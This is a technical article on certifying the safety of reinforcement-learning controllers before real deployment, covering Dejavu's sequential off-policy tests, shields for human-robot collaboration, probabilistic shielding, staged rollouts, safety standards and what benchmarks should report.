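A company may want to update its policy many times, and the chances of a wrong approval add up. If each test has a 1% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the guarantee is worthless after 100 tests. Dejavu starts with a lifetime budget α and releases a shrinking share of it each time:

α/2, α/6, α/12, …, α/((k + 1)(k + 2)), …

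These shares add up to α however many there are. When a policy passes, its share carries over to later tests, so the tests don't have to become ever stricter. If α₀ is the chance that the original controller was unsafe, then

P(any deployed policy ever exceeds the cost limit) ≤ α₀ + α

Tangri and Calliess used 0.025 and 0.075, for a total of 10%. An operator who finds this too high can lower it with relatively little extra data, because the data requirement depends on the logarithm of α. Cutting α to a tenth of its value raises the minimum data for the first test by about 58%.

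### How far a new policy can move

As with the sepsis policies, a few heavily weighted episodes can dominate the estimate when the two policies differ. An episode's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, if the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take the recorded action at each of 200 steps, and about 1/28,000 if it is 5% less likely.

Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel in practice, but only if the policies are close. Over a 1,000-step episode, a typical difference of 3% per step in either direction already makes the final weight vary by a factor of roughly 2.7.

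Dejavu's experiments capped the weights at about that value. With this cap and a cost limit of 8, the paper's formula for the minimum data gives the following for the first test:

| True cost of the new policy | Episodes needed on average, at least |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2,100 |
| 6 | 1,050 |
| 4 | 520 |

The program stopped after 1,024 episodes, so a policy with a cost of 7 would usually fail even though it is safe. A policy that uses its whole cost limit, as an ideal optimizer would, can't pass. Raising the cap to 17,000 to allow for less similar policies would increase the last figure in the table from 520 to more than three million. An operator can therefore use this test to improve a controller in small steps, but not to justify a completely different one.

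Each training run on the two robot tasks used an average of 8.7 to 9.6 million "production" steps. A robot that acts 20 times a second would take about five days to collect that many. A policy that adjusts a cooling plant or insulin dose every five minutes would take over 80 years, unless it could pool data from many buildings or patients.

### What the guarantee assumes

The "production" systems were simulations, altered versions of two CRAX tasks and a small grid puzzle about crossing a frozen lake. In the robot tasks, for example, the motors were 10% to 30% stronger than in the training simulator, and on the Point robot's Goal task each command also took effect one step late. Dejavu kept within its 10% allowance on all three and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. But each experiment had only 20 runs, and even zero failures in that many runs would be compatible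 with a failure rate of 14%.

The proof also needs several conditions to hold on the real system:

- Costs have a known maximum, and the operator can measure them.
- The weights never reach the cap.
- Nobody trains or selects the new policy using data from the controller it would replace.
- Episodes are independent and start from the same range of situations, and the system doesn't change over time.
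- The original controller is safe.

The condition on the weights failed in the experiments. Capping the weights reduces their total, which makes a policy look safer than it is. The runs kept 98% of the total weight on the frozen lake, 92% on the Goal task and 80% on a running task. If 20% were missing at every step of the running task, the test could underestimate the cost by up to 20, four times the limit. The real error was probably much smaller, since separate evaluations of the deployed policies didn't reveal a problem. However, the proof doesn't strictly cover those runs.

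The records of a fixed rule-based controller contain little or nothing about other actions, which is the difficulty the cooling team met. An operator would have to add some randomness to the old controller before the test could evaluate a policy that acts differently, and a hospital or grid operator might reasonably refuse to do that.

The guarantee also covers only average discounted cost. At a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 8 corresponds to about 80 unsafe steps per 1,000, over three times the usual benchmark limit. Discounting gives late violations very little weight, so a policy that was safe for 500 steps and unsafe for the next 500 would have a discounted cost of only about 0.65.

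For an operator with no controller yet, the most important limitation is that Dejavu can't justify deploying the first policy. In the robot experiments, the initial policy trained in the simulator with a much stricter cost limit, and the team then ran it for 256 episodes on the "production" system to check that it was safe. On a real machine, that check would carry the risk of running a policy not yet shown to be safe there.

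### Earlier deployment tests

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) approved a new policy only if a statistical bound gave 95% confidence that it would perform at least as well as the old one. They used a fifth of the recorded episodes to choose the policy and the rest to test it. The bound came from their *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015).

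On Mountain Car, a simple task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the strictest version of the test needed 900 episodes to approve an improvement, while a version that used approximate statistics needed as few as 50. Fewer than 0.6% of the approximate version's approvals on that task were wrong, below the permitted 5%.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that if each update has a chance δ of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one wrong approval would not exceed 2δ over any number of updates. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k updates. At 5% per update, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates. Dejavu's shrinking shares solve this problem.

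*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) presents a more general version that lets users define the harm themselves. Its "Seldonian" algorithms return a result only if they can show with high confidence that it meets the user's requirement. Otherwise, they report that they found no solution.

In a test on a simulated patient, the algorithm chose insulin doses before meals. It found an improvement with one to five months of data and never increased low blood sugar in 200 trials. An ordinary algorithm often did, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. Each episode lasted one day and included only a few meals, so the weights could not grow much.

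*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applied the same kind of test to constrained problems. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tried to reduce the amount of data needed by combining the weights with a model's predictions, so the weights only have to correct the model's errors. On Mountain Car, this method could approve policies that differed more from the old one. Dejavu doesn't use it because the estimate can take a wider range of values, which raises the minimum amount of data required.

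Such tests appear to be moving toward real data. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) learns from the operating records of a flexible bus service and approves a new policy only if a lower bound on its performance beats the existing policy. Bus records are a good place to start because poor decisions usually cause delays rather than injuries.

### What a shield can guarantee

An operator can also run a little-tested policy if a shield blocks its dangerous actions. The evidence then has to show that the shield works. This is usually easier, because a shield can be much simpler than the policy and the same shield can protect every later version of the policy.

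Human-robot gym, a suite from the Technical University of Munich, has a shield built in. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024), in *Human-Robot Gym*, describe eight tasks in which a simulated robot arm works beside a person, for example handing over an object. The person's movements come from recordings of real people. Each of the policy's actions lasts about 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks it 25 times in that period:

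1. It plans the next small step toward what the policy wants, followed by an emergency stop.
2. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy until it has stopped, and all the space that any part of the person could reach in the same time.
3. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the small step.
4. If they do, the arm carries out the emergency stop from the last plan that passed.

Every approved step has a safe stop already prepared. If the arm starts at rest, it can always stop before it touches the person. Handovers require contact, so the shield first slows the arm to 5 millimeters per second.

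The guarantee depends on how fast people move and how well the sensors track them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later version of the shield, gives 1.6 meters per second as a typical assumed maximum speed for each body part. At that speed, a hand can move 16 centimeters if the robot arm needs a tenth of a second to stop, and another 8 centimeters during a sensor delay of 50 milliseconds. If a worker stumbles and throws out a hand at 3 meters per second, the hand would move 45 centimeters in the same 150 milliseconds, and the proof would no longer apply because the hand exceeded the assumed speed.

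The later shield also assumes a known maximum error in the person's measured position. In the experiments, a motion-tracking system kept the error within this limit. A factory with ordinary cameras would have to show that they meet the same limit, even when a pallet hides someone's arm. In the gym, the shield gets the person's position from the simulator, and adding noise and delay is optional.

A shield doesn't make a policy useful either. None of the learning methods in the study could take an object from a person or stack blocks with a person. The published results cover success rates and rewards, but not how often the shield intervened. The gym's developers do report that in an earlier study, a policy trained in the gym worked with people on a real robot.

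### When "never" is too strict

Some systems can't avoid all risk, so their shields have to allow a small probability of harm and can only give a weaker guarantee. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that common shields of this kind check each action separately and don't guarantee a limit on the overall risk. A shield that allows any action with a 1% risk of a crash could allow 100 of them in a row, for a total risk of about 63%.

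Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can enforce such a limit without sometimes interfering with a safe policy. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms at random, a shortcut in either room always causes a crash, and the operator accepts a crash in half of all runs. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the first room meets the limit, while one that takes it in both rooms always crashes. The two policies behave identically in the first room, so a shield there has no data to distinguish them. To enforce the limit, the shield has to block the shortcut in at least one room, which interferes with a safe policy that takes the shortcut only in that room. The researchers offer shields that become more permissive as they process more records, but these can need very large logs.

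All these guarantees hold only within the shield's model of the world, which can sometimes be learned from experience. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield with a learned model allowed about as many violations as one with the true model in most test environments, but the program had to explore those environments to learn the model.

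Perception is harder to model. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) avoids modeling it directly, but needs carefully collected calibration data and still assumes a mathematical model of everything else that affects safety. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that the data used to model sensor errors never exactly match conditions in deployment. In a related problem, the diabetes shield's prediction errors were larger than its safety margin for some patients.

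### Moving in stages

Engineers usually increase a policy's control over the real system step by step. The table shows what each stage can add.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | The real control computer runs a simulated machine | Late commands, software faults | Errors in the simulated physics |
| Shadow operation | The policy receives live data, but the old controller acts | Implausible commands, missing or unfamiliar inputs | How the machine would respond to the policy |
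| Limited authority | The policy acts within a narrow range or for short periods | Real responses to its commands | Behavior outside that range |
| Full use with a fallback | The policy acts freely until a monitor or person takes over | Rare failures, effects of wear | Failures too fast for the fallback |

Shadow operation, in which the old controller drives and the new policy's choices are only recorded, is safe but easy to overrate. If the policy would turn left at a junction and the old controller turns right, the policy's next inputs come from a corridor it would not have entered. Its mistakes therefore can't compound as they would if it were driving. Dejavu's reweighting corrects for this, but only when the old controller sometimes turns left there too.

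Limited authority can also mean using the new policy only part of the time. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh searched among mixtures that follow the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. With α at 0.5, an action that the old controller chose 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70% under the mixture. This keeps the importance weights small, but the new policy's actions are just as dangerous when they occur.

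Several deployed systems went through such stages. Google's cooling software recommended settings to people before it applied them, and the X-62A flew defensive maneuvers before close-range fights. Each stage needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when to continue and when to go back. Without one, a team can keep adjusting the policy until it performs well for a week by chance.

### What standards ask for

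Safety standards mostly call for an argument that a particular product is safe in a particular setting. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use. It sets no pass mark for driving tests. ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Developers who follow it test known hazardous situations and search for ones they don't yet know about.

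Aviation guidance is less settled for learned controllers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers learning from labeled and unlabeled data but leaves reinforcement learning for later. ASTM F3269, an aircraft standard, offers another approach, in which a simpler monitor and backup keep a complex function within safe bounds. This resembles the arrangement on the X-62A, and it means that most of the evidence must show that the monitor works.

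None of these documents treats a benchmark score as proof of safety. A score could support the claim that a team chose a sensible training method, but to support a claim about collisions in a warehouse, the team would also have to show that the simulator, cost function and test situations match the warehouse.

Meeting a standard isn't always enough to justify real use. The 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2, which covers industrial robots, includes a mode in which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 meters per second. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed safe contact forces at that speed. A robot with 100 kilograms of moving mass carries ten times the energy of one with 10 kilograms at the same speed. They also cite experiments in which a person who was free to move could withstand up to 20 times more force than one pinned against a surface.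 A cost function that counts every contact as 1 doesn't account for the robot's mass or whether the person is pinned.

### What a benchmark would have to report

A benchmark can't replace a safety case, but it could supply more of the evidence for one. No suite yet combines the following.

| Evidence | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Matched simulated and real trials | ManiGuard | Policies trained with a cost limit, and more than two scenes |
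| Risk in the worst episodes | CRAX, with 128 test episodes per policy | Published violation rates and averages for the worst episodes |
| Tests under changed conditions | Safe-control-gym, and Dejavu's altered simulators | The same changes on a real machine |
| Intervals for the violation rate | *Certified Safety Curation* | The same calculation for physical trials |
| Results with a shield in place | Human-robot gym | How often the shield intervened |

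Confidence intervals would be the easiest addition. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which selects safer training data for offline learning, counts how many of 100 test episodes went over budget and calculates an upper limit on the true rate. If two did, for example, the 95% upper limit is about 6%. Repeating the tests with 2,000 episodes changed none of the paper's 15 verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe".

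This agreement is reassuring about those policies, but 100 episodes are too few to guarantee that average cost stays within the usual limit of 25. Even if all 100 had zero cost, up to 3% of all episodes could be unsafe at every step. With 1,000 steps per episode, the average cost could then be as high as 30. If 2,000 episodes had zero cost, the average could be no higher than 1.5.

Matched real trials would take more time but would still be feasible. A laboratory would need about 430 runs per policy to have a good chance of telling a 5% collision rate from a 10% one. Five policies would take about 2,150 runs, or 36 hours at a minute each, plus the time to reset the scene. The Jackal team has already completed 500 runs with one method. The same laboratory could then repeat the runs under changed conditions and publish the violations for each condition separately.
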